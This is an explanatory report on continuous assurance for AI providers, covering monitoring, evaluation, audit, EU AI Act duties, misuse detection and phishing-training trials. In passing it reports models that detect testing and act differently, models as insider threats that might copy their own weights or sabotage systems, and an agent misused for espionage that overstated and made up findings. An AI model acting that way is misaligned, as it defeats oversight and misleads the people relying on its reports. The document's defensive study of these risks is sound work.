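# Continuous assurance for AI service providers: security monitoring, staff training, evaluation, risk assessment and independent audit

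## What continuous assurance is and why one check before release is not enough

In continuous assurance, a company that offers an AI service keeps showing itself and outsiders that the service is still safe, secure and as described. Assurance means evidence, gathered and judged, that justifies confidence in a claim, such as that a chatbot refuses to help with fraud or that no outsider can read its users' conversations. Assurance is continuous when the company renews that evidence on a schedule, and whenever something relevant changes, for as long as the service runs.

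An AI provider is an organisation that offers an AI model, or a service built on one, to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses a provider's AI system in its own work. A hospital that buys a transcription tool is a deployer, and the firm that sells the tool is a provider. The European Union's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. Under its current wording, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that releases a product under its own name counts as a provider even if another firm built it, whether or not users pay.

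A hypothetical provider with 2,000 staff sells other organisations an assistant for drafting text and answering questions. The assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a day. The provider wrote the application, which consists of the assistant's standing instructions, the filter that blocks harmful requests, and the account system. Another company owns and hosts the underlying language model.

### Monitoring, evaluation, risk assessment and audit

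People often use these terms interchangeably. Monitoring is watching the live service. Evaluation is testing it with inputs the tester chooses. Risk assessment is judging how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. An independent audit is an examination against stated criteria by a party outside the provider and free of its influence.

Suppose the invented provider's monitoring shows that questions about drug doses have risen from 200 a day to 3,000. This reveals a change in use, but not whether the answers are good. To evaluate the answers, staff put 500 prepared dosing questions to the assistant, compare the replies with a pharmacist's, and find that 20 are wrong. For the risk assessment, they apply that 4% error rate to the 3,000 daily questions and get about 120 wrong answers a day, if real questions resemble the prepared ones. Someone then has to estimate how many people will act on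 those answers and how badly they could be hurt. An auditor later checks whether the 500 questions were a fair sample and whether anyone did anything about the 20 failures.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow a distinction from business accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements and records, and assurance also covers the processes that produced the records. They associate AI audits with looking back at outcomes and finding fault, and assurance with work throughout a system's life to improve it. They still count audit as a major part of assurance, and acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of assurance. A customer therefore learns rather little from a claim that a service has passed an audit without knowing what the auditor examined.

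### How a sound finding goes out of date

In March the invented provider tests its assistant with 1,000 requests that the assistant should refuse. The filter stops 950 and the model refuses the other 50, so no harmful answer comes out. This is a good result, but even at the time of the test it doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, or about 0.3%.

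Then the company that hosts the model replaces it with a newer version. The invented provider changes none of its own code, but the new model answers one in ten of the harmful requests that get past the filter, so the same 1,000 requests would now produce 5 harmful answers. The March result is still correct for the old system, but the provider will not learn that the new one behaves differently until it repeats the test or somebody complains.

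In June customers object that the filter blocks harmless questions about medicines, and an engineer loosens it. It now stops 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests. The model answers one in ten of the 200 that get through, so harmful answers rise from 5 to 20. If the engineer had tried the looser filter with the March model, which refused everything that reached it in the test, the change might well have appeared to do no harm. Checking each change separately against the March baseline (the measured state the provider compares later results with) would miss most of the damage.

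In September a group of schools signs up, and thirteen-year-olds start using the assistant. The software is the same as in August and would get the same test score, but the same answer can now do more harm. Advice on fasting that an office worker would ignore may be dangerous to a child. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a workshop participant who wanted to know who is really using a system, for example children or doctors, because the answer "changes the stakes". Here the provider has to redo its risk assessment first, and the new assessment will probably show a need for tests nobody thought of in March.

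### Forerunners in accounting and computer security

Company auditors met this problem decades ago, when accounts moved from paper into large computer systems. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published in 1991) describes a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories developed for the company's internal auditors. *The CPAS / CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) explains how it worked. Copies of a billing system's regular management reports went over a network to a separate audit workstation. Software there extracted a few figures, such as the number of bills due to go out, the number held back because of serious errors and the total dollars billed. It compared each figure with a standard and checked that the figures agreed with one another. Dollars billed should equal the invoices received, less those that failed checks, plus or minus any change in the invoices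 on hold. A large enough mismatch set off an alarm. Alarms ranged from notices of minor faults in the auditing system itself to warnings to top management of a crisis.

Tests that auditors would normally run once a year could run daily, and the auditors needed to step in only for exceptions. Continuous auditing cost more to set up than an ordinary audit, however, and Vasarhelyi thought that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set sensible alarm thresholds. The method applies only partly to AI, because auditors can check that billing sums balance but have no equation for checking whether a chatbot answered a question correctly.

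A US federal computer system needs official permission before it may operate. In *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011) argue for continuous checking because this permission rests on evidence from one point in time, while the system and the threats to it keep changing. A 2002 law already required agencies to assess their security controls at least once a year. The guidance calls for checks as often as the risk warrants.

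It also counts checks as continuous if they are frequent enough to support the decisions that depend on them. Data collection always happens at intervals, however short, and Dempsey and colleagues call it impractical to assess every aspect of every control at all times. Their warning that dashboards can create "a false sense of security" when nobody confirms that the numbers are still relevant applies equally to AI.

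### What NIST found about monitoring AI

NIST has surveyed the difficulties of monitoring AI, but a method for doing it is still some way off. Rao and colleagues, writing for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in March 2026, drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops were attended by 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts, and 157 people at a session with the NIST AI Consortium. The researchers sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the right-hand column below apply these categories to the invented provider.

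| Category | Question in the NIST survey | What the invented provider might track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of dosing questions with a correct answer |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Response times and outages at the model's host |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? | How often users act on an answer without checking it |
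| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Stolen accounts and attempts to get round the filter |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Customers who break the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Pupils' learning over a school year |

There are reasons to monitor a service after release even if it does not change. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled conditions that do not resemble real use. A model can give different outputs for the same input. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

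The central finding on how to monitor is a lack of trusted guidelines and standards for methods and tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Others did not know what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly, or whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Participants also asked for baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review, which is close to what Vasarhelyi found missing in 1996. Sets of questions with reliably correct answers are also scarce, and without them a provider often cannot tell whether its service has got worse. Basic terms were unsettled too, and one participant asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?"

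This evidence shows what practitioners found hard in the first half of 2025. The quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the workshops, and the literature search ended in June 2025, so some of the gaps may have narrowed. The researchers did not measure how often monitoring fails or how much harm it prevents. But since practitioners cannot agree on what to measure, when a provider says it "monitors continuously", it is worth asking what it monitors and against which threshold.

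### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act applies to providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to deployers in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if people in the EU use their system's output. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks. Providers of these models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and enforcement of those duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They can voluntarily use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety and security chapter is for models that pose systemic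 risk, which is roughly the risk of severe, large-scale harm.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the first delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards, a shortage also raised at the NIST workshops. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that sensitive-use systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the new duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Many older systems will therefore come under the duties only if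 an update counts as a substantial modification.

### When one company supplies the model and another the application

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the supplier of a model and the provider of the application can be different companies with separate duties, as they are for the invented provider. Its supplier has to keep the model's documentation up to date and make information available to companies that build on the model, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. A supplier that has signed the Code undertakes to deliver the necessary documents within 14 days, unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. The invented provider's assistant handles 14 million conversations in that time, so the provider would be wise to secure advance notice of model changes in its contract.

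The invented provider is responsible for what it built and for what it tells customers about the whole service. Its customers, the deployers, are responsible for how their own people use the assistant. No one party has all the information needed to oversee the service. The supplier is the first to know about a new model version but may not know that children are using the assistant. The invented provider can read complaints and knows that its engineer loosened the filter, but it cannot inspect the model's training data. The schools know their pupils' ages but very little about either piece of software. Several of the papers that Rao and colleagues collected describe this problem, and one observes that model developers do not learn how customers use a model unless a deployer monitors the use and passes the information back.

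*Article 25* of the Act, in the European Commission's official online text, will require the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier owes. Under the same article, if a customer of the invented provider turns the general-purpose assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, that customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The invented provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified beforehand that customers must not change the assistant into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of service might be enough to exempt it, and the customer could end up with the duties but without much of the evidence needed to meet them.

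Who supervises an AI application also depends on who developed its underlying model. Cooley explains that under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office alone supervises an application whose provider also developed the model, with exceptions for sectors such as law enforcement and finance. The invented provider uses another company's model, so a national authority would normally supervise its application, while the AI Office supervises the model's supplier.

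## Security monitoring: detecting attack, theft and misuse

Security monitoring means watching systems, accounts and use for signs of attack, theft or misuse. It resembles the AT&T auditors' monitoring of billing figures, except that attackers try to avoid detection. Attacks are also very rare among a million ordinary conversations a day, so most alarms are false. Repeated testing is better suited to detecting a gradual fall in the quality of answers, which is a separate problem.

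### From log entry to response

Suppose somebody steals an API key from one of the invented provider's customers. An API key is a long password that gives one program access to another, so the thief can run the assistant in the customer's name and at their expense.

The provider's logs, the records that its software writes automatically, contain the evidence of what the thief does. For each request, the log might hold the time, the key, the network address, the filter's decision and the version of the model that answered. Other logs cover staff sign-ins, changes to settings and copied files. Somebody has to decide in advance what to record because, according to the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident. Logging is harder when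 a service is split between companies. The invented provider's logs, for example, don't cover its supplier's servers. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the unsolved problems of monitoring.

Software then searches the logs for suspicious activity, using rules and classifiers. A rule is a fixed condition, for example that a key is sending five times its usual traffic from a country where its owner has never used it. A classifier is a program trained on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It scores each conversation and raises an alert when the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also flags more innocent people. Rules are easy to explain but find only what someone anticipated. Classifiers can recognise variations, though an analyst may struggle to explain why one raised an alert.

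An analyst sorts the alerts by urgency and investigates. For the stolen key, the analyst might check whether the customer has just opened an office abroad. If not, the provider cancels the key, saves the logs, tells the customer and searches for the same network address in other accounts. It should not ban the account, because that would punish the victim. Afterwards, someone should check why the alert came when it did and adjust the rules.

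### Detection metrics and the base-rate problem

The detection rate is the share of malicious events that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged events that are malicious. Time to detection is how long malicious activity goes on before the provider notices it.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all events that are truly malicious. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

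precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose 10 of the invented provider's million daily conversations are malicious, and its detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Despite this accuracy, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alerts a day, against an average of 9.5 real ones. At five minutes each, the alerts would take about 84 hours to read, a day's work for more than ten analysts.

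The provider therefore adds a second check, which passes on 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Malicious conversations per day | Harmless conversations per day | Share that is malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the first detector | 9.5 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 8.55 | about 10 | 46% |

Reading the remaining alerts takes about an hour and a half. But the second check also discards nearly one real alert a day, which lowers the overall detection rate from 95% to 85.5%.

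This calculation assumes that the two checks make their errors independently, so that the second clears 99% of the harmless conversations the first has flagged. That is often too optimistic. A crime novelist who asks about poisons may trigger both checks if both read the same text. If the second check also flagged 20% of the first one's false alerts, 200 would remain and precision would be about 4%. It is better for the second check to use different evidence, such as the age of the account and its payment history. The provider should also measure the second check's error rates on conversations that the first has flagged, because a random sample would understate them.

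The detection rate is the hardest of these figures to establish, because a provider does not see the attacks it misses. Reading a random 10,000 conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of turning up a malicious one. Staff can plant test attacks instead. If they plant 100 and the detector catches 95, the true rate for attacks of that kind is probably between about 89% and 98%. The test does not measure how well the detector catches attacks that staff did not think of.

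Monitoring whole accounts rather than single conversations improves detection considerably. If a weak detector catches only 30% of misuse conversations, a rule that requires three flags on one account would still find about 96% of misusers who hold 20 such conversations. An honest account with 20 conversations and a 0.1% false positive rate per conversation would have about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the same rule. These figures again assume that errors are independent, and the novelist will probably still trigger the rule.

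*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a score that could be used to decide which alerts to open first. The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each actor's score, from 0 to 100, is the sum of ratings for the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

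Guru and colleagues add the factors in their cyber risk score, whereas traditional formulas multiply them, because they want to notice a person who has built working malware before that person uses it. Suppose an analyst rates someone 0.9 for threat, 0.8 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, because there is no known victim. Multiplying these ratings gives 0, while adding them gives 1.7 out of 3. Because the score adds its factors, it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

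Counting suspicious acts would be a poor way to judge risk. Among the 832 accounts, the number of attack techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (r = 0.27). The type of activity was more informative. The 54 actors who used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Anthropic assigned all these ratings itself.

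### The provider's own systems and the Code's security commitment

A provider has to monitor its staff accounts, servers and suppliers. If it develops its own model, it also has to guard the weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits signatories to protecting their models against unauthorised release or access and against theft. It covers models with systemic risk, so here it applies to the invented provider's supplier. Models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download are exempt, presumably because a thief would gain little. Otherwise the commitment lasts until the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them.

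A signatory first states which attackers it means to withstand, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. It then takes measures such as these:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- an alert when somebody copies weights to a device outside the company's management
- a check, at least every six months, of which people and software may reach the weights
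- intrusion detection on all networks and devices, with a security team to follow up the alerts

A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. The Code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum time to detection. The security team's response must be "timely and effective", so one signatory could take an hour and another a week.

Even an hour may be a long time to leave a security alert unreviewed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a break-in where criminals went from one developer's stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A team that reviews its alerts every morning would have found out only after the criminals had taken control.

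The invented provider has no model weights to steal, but it holds an access key to its supplier's model, and its contractors may hold that key too. Anthropic describes another criminal who broke into an AI vendor's automated testing environment and stole the keys to several companies' models. The attacker then targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. If one of the invented provider's contractors were attacked this way, the first sign might be unusual traffic on the provider's key, in logs that only the supplier can see. The provider would therefore benefit from an agreement that the supplier will pass on such warnings.

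### Customers' use of the service

Some misuse comes from thieves using an honest customer's account. In the cases Anthropic describes, attackers used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, and a political hacker ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. The thief gets free computing, and the activity appears in the logs under the customer's account. The customer may be the first to notice the theft, because the bill includes the thief's usage.

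In other cases the customer is the one misusing the service, and the harm may not be visible in any single conversation. One company used Claude to run fake profiles on a family of dating apps, and these profiles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. About three in four of the profiles that users saw were run by AI, and users could not tell which. The company's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app. The deception and the money-making happened outside the conversations, so a classifier that read one exchange at a time had little to detect.

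Investigators therefore look for links between accounts and for evidence outside the provider's own service. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media posts about American data centres and tariffs. Staff matched the output to posts on X. They linked one cluster to a wider network on X, partly because accounts from both had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Most posts drew little or no reaction, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale for how far such campaigns spread, so detecting it probably prevented little harm.

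Monitoring use is also the main defence against unauthorised distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the answers of another's. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so it would not trigger the alerts in Commitment 6. The largest campaign Anthropic has measured involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, and Anthropic attributes it to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign ran to nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Banning one pool of accounts helped only briefly, because the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic is accusing a competitor, and outsiders cannot inspect the account data behind the accusation.

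### Actions taken by AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's files. It needs separate monitoring because it can do damage without a person acting on its answer.

Suppose the invented provider adds an agent that arranges meetings. The agent needs the calendar and email, but has no need to open the payroll file. Checking a log of every tool it uses against a list of permissions gives a much clearer alarm than a classifier's rating of a conversation. The list can't catch everything, because an agent that is allowed to send email can send a confidential document to the wrong person.

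The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* counts models among the possible insider threats, since a model might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage the company's systems. One measure against this is to run the model in a sandbox, an environment closed off from everything else.

Agents also act faster than people can read. An agent may take hundreds of actions before an analyst reads an alert, so the software has to block first and let people investigate afterwards. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block prohibited cyber activity request by request. Work that could serve either attack or defence goes through a programme for verified security professionals. Blocking makes false positives more harmful, because each one interrupts somebody's legitimate work, while an ordinary false alert takes up five minutes of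 an analyst's time.

Experts still regard much of this as unbuilt. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and elsewhere. It ranked frameworks for managing and auditing what agents are allowed to do third for importance. Risk management for agents, including continuous monitoring, came tenth for importance and fourth for value for money. One author co-founded a firm that develops agent-monitoring tools, and three others work for a company that sells security testing. They disclose these conflicts, and independent reviewers took them into account when examining the paper. The ranking is decent evidence of which tools are missing, but not of whether those tools would work.

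### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest public account of a single detection. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed attackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' systems. It attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

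People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

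The operators had deceived the model about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its busiest, the operation made several requests a second, faster than any person could type. Guru and colleagues later gave the group the maximum risk score of 100. A count of attack techniques would not have singled it out, because it had used 30 and several low-risk actors had used more.

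During the ten-day inquiry, investigators banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations where they thought it appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its classifiers and began developing an early-warning system for autonomous attacks. Banning the accounts may not have ended the intrusions, because there were signs the group had already passed its access to other teams.

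Outsiders have reason to be cautious about parts of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other defenders could have looked for in their own logs. It also did not set out its evidence for the link to the Chinese state. The 80 to 90% figure is based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. Anthropic saw only that side of the operation, and the AI's share would be lower if people also did work by hand or with other tools. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long it took to detect, which would be the best measure of how well its monitoring performed.

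### The threat in late 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This time it published technical traces for several cases, which other defenders can check. In a study of banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found that the share of actors at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

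The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September, affecting organisations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible if attackers are mostly using old weaknesses, and none of the weaknesses described in the November warning was new. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

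This is fairly encouraging for a provider's own systems, because the attack tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later ones may be quieter. Speed is the bigger worry, because attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. A yearly search for such keys is no longer enough.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity is seldom confined to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models, so one company may see a campaign's fake letters and another its malware. This is a good argument for sharing warnings, and the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing information and incidents as their second most important priority.

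The providers' reports show that monitoring finds real and sometimes serious misuse, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does so. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable and novel, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Neither publication gives the number of innocent accounts banned or an estimate of the attacks missed, so readers cannot calculate the detection rate, false positive rate or precision of the company's monitoring as a whole.

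### Logging and privacy

All these investigations depended on someone examining what users had typed or uploaded. OpenAI learned about one influence operation's aims partly from work reports that its operators had asked ChatGPT to edit. But the same logs also contain sick people's questions about doses and things thirteen-year-olds have shared in confidence. An analyst might misuse the logs, or an intruder might steal them.

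People can even end up in the logs of a company they never chose. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days without telling them. One of those customers was an engineer whose requests contained internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. The engineer had no way of knowing that Claude was answering. Anthropic discovered this by investigating its own traffic, and in the process it saw information that Moonshot's customers had not meant to share with it.

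The usual reply is to analyse use in ways that reveal as little as possible about individuals. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis among its examples of monitoring after release. Metadata is information about a conversation, such as its time and length, but not its text. The invented provider could also have software reduce each conversation to a topic, remove names, and show staff only topics that at least 100 accounts have raised. Staff would then notice the jump in dosing questions without reading any of them.

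That method works for common patterns but is nearly useless for rare ones. Ten malicious conversations in a million would never reach the minimum of 100 accounts. To find them, software has to examine every conversation, and a person has to read the few that it flags. A sensible compromise is to let staff open a conversation only after an alert, and to log each time they do. Better precision protects privacy as well as saving work. Adding the second check to the first detector would cut the number of innocent conversations analysts read from about 1,000 a day to about 10.

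Deciding how long to keep the text is harder. If the invented provider deleted conversations after seven days and discovered a stolen key after three weeks, it would have lost the first two weeks of the thief's conversations. Keeping conversations for 30 days would preserve that evidence, but an intruder could then steal 30 million of them.

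## Staff training and what it changes

A rule against opening conversations without an alert works only if staff know it and follow it, even on busy days. Companies usually rely on training for this. They can easily prove that a course took place, but it is harder to establish whether it changed what staff do at work. Several large trials have tested this for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or get people to open harmful files.

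### Who needs training, and in what

A general course could teach all 2,000 of the hypothetical provider's staff to recognise and report phishing emails. But it would not have helped the engineer who loosened the filter in June, who needed to know that the model had changed since the March tests.

| Staff | A mistake that matters | What they need to learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers who change the model, filter or settings | Loosening the filter without testing it on the current model | Which changes call for which tests |
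| Staff who can reach user conversations, the supplier's key or, at a model developer, the weights | Pasting the key into a shared document | How to handle secrets, and what to do in the first minutes after a leak |
| Alert reviewers | Banning a customer whose key a thief has stolen | How theft differs from misuse by the customer, and how often the detector is wrong |
| Evaluators | Passing a fluent but wrong answer about a drug dose | How to mark to a fixed standard, and when to ask a pharmacist |
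| Managers who decide in an incident | Waiting for certainty while an intruder copies data | Who may switch off the service, and whom to tell |

### What the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 ask for

Article 4 of the AI Act has required providers and deployers to address their staff's AI literacy since February 2025. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to understand its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A phishing course alone would therefore probably not meet the requirement.

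The original wording, which the German firm DATUREX reproduces, called for measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy. Under the amended text, in force since 27 July 2026, organisations must take measures to help develop that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Cooley describes the change as a shift towards the Commission and member states supporting companies. The new article does give the Commission and member states that task, but the main duty stays with providers and deployers, according to the text quoted in *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

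The duty also covers contractors, and what it requires depends on the context, including the people an organisation uses the system on. When the schools signed up in September, the invented provider should have asked whether its evaluators and alert reviewers knew enough about thirteen-year-olds.

The Bundesnetzagentur says the Act does not require a particular training format, a certificate or an AI officer. The agency recommends recording what each course covered, how long it lasted and who took part, and checking regularly whether it met its aims. Those records could matter after an accident, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

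ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for managing an organisation's AI work. According to Advisera's *How to organize ISO 42001 training and awareness*, clause 7.2 requires a company to define the competences each role needs, check that staff have them through education, training or experience, and keep records as proof. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* adds that under clause 7.3 everyone involved must understand the company's AI policy, how their own work contributes and the consequences of breaking the rules.

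The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical edition of the standard, defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". An attendance list doesn't show that ability, but a company could probably satisfy clause 7.2 with diplomas and past jobs, without watching anyone do the work.

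### Completion, knowledge and behaviour

Suppose 1,900 of the invented provider's 2,000 staff finish a security course, and their average quiz score rises from 60% to 85%. The 95% completion rate and the higher scores show that most staff got to the end of the course and knew more when they took the quiz, but not whether they behave differently. To measure behaviour, the provider has to send a fake phishing email without warning and count how many people type in their passwords. It also needs to send the same email to an untrained group, because a low count among trained staff could just mean that the email was easy to spot.

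Training improves knowledge much more than behaviour. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined the results of 69 studies. Training had a large effect on outcomes such as knowledge and attitudes, improving them by about 1.02 standard deviations. For behaviour, the estimate was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. The researchers conclude that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour. That seems too strong, since the interval includes both a large benefit and no effect. Still, a provider that reports only quiz scores is using the measure that makes training look more effective.

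### What the phishing trials found

Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks, a practice called embedded training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this practice at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly split 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups saw different kinds of lesson after clicking, and the control group saw only an error page.

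The lessons lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 14%. The trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. Across the trained groups, the click rate for the holiday email ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%, compared with 31.0% in the control group.

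One likely reason is that few staff read the lessons. Over half the visits ended within ten seconds, and staff completed the lesson in only 24% of them. In a typical round about 10% of staff clicked, so the other 90% saw no lesson, although 56% clicked at least once over the eight months.

People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people in the same groups who had not. The lesson may have worked, or careful people may be more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because finishing a static page brought no such benefit. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, since staff had to answer every question to finish the interactive lesson, and that may have selected a different sort of person.

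The hospital staff also had to take a general security course every year. Earlier studies had found that quiz scores fall back to their old level within about five months, so if the course protected people, those who had just taken it should have clicked less. Instead, they clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. On average, 83.7% of staff were up to date with the course, but being up to date didn't predict who would click. But the study had no group that never took the course, so it can't rule out a lasting benefit from the first time.

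Training can also make staff more likely to fall for phishing. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent eight fake phishing emails over 15 months to 14,733 employees of a company with logistics, finance, transport and IT businesses. A random half were to see a voluntary training page if they fell for one. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, against 647 in the other half. The training half also took more dangerous actions, such as entering a password (2,730 against 2,155).

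A survey afterwards suggested why. Of the respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

A later trial had more favorable results for the practice. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three fake emails over about six weeks to 4,554 employees. Among people who fell for at least one, 7.9% of the control group (about ten people) fell for all three, against 0.7% (about one person) of those who saw the lesson. Other staff received no lesson, only a warning email, copied to their manager, that a second failure would mean compulsory training. They did at least as well as those who saw the lesson. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from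 the reminder rather than the content. Six weeks is too short to show how long the effect of a reminder lasts.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied 12,511 participants at an American financial technology firm and found that training had no significant effect on how often they clicked links in phishing emails or reported the emails.

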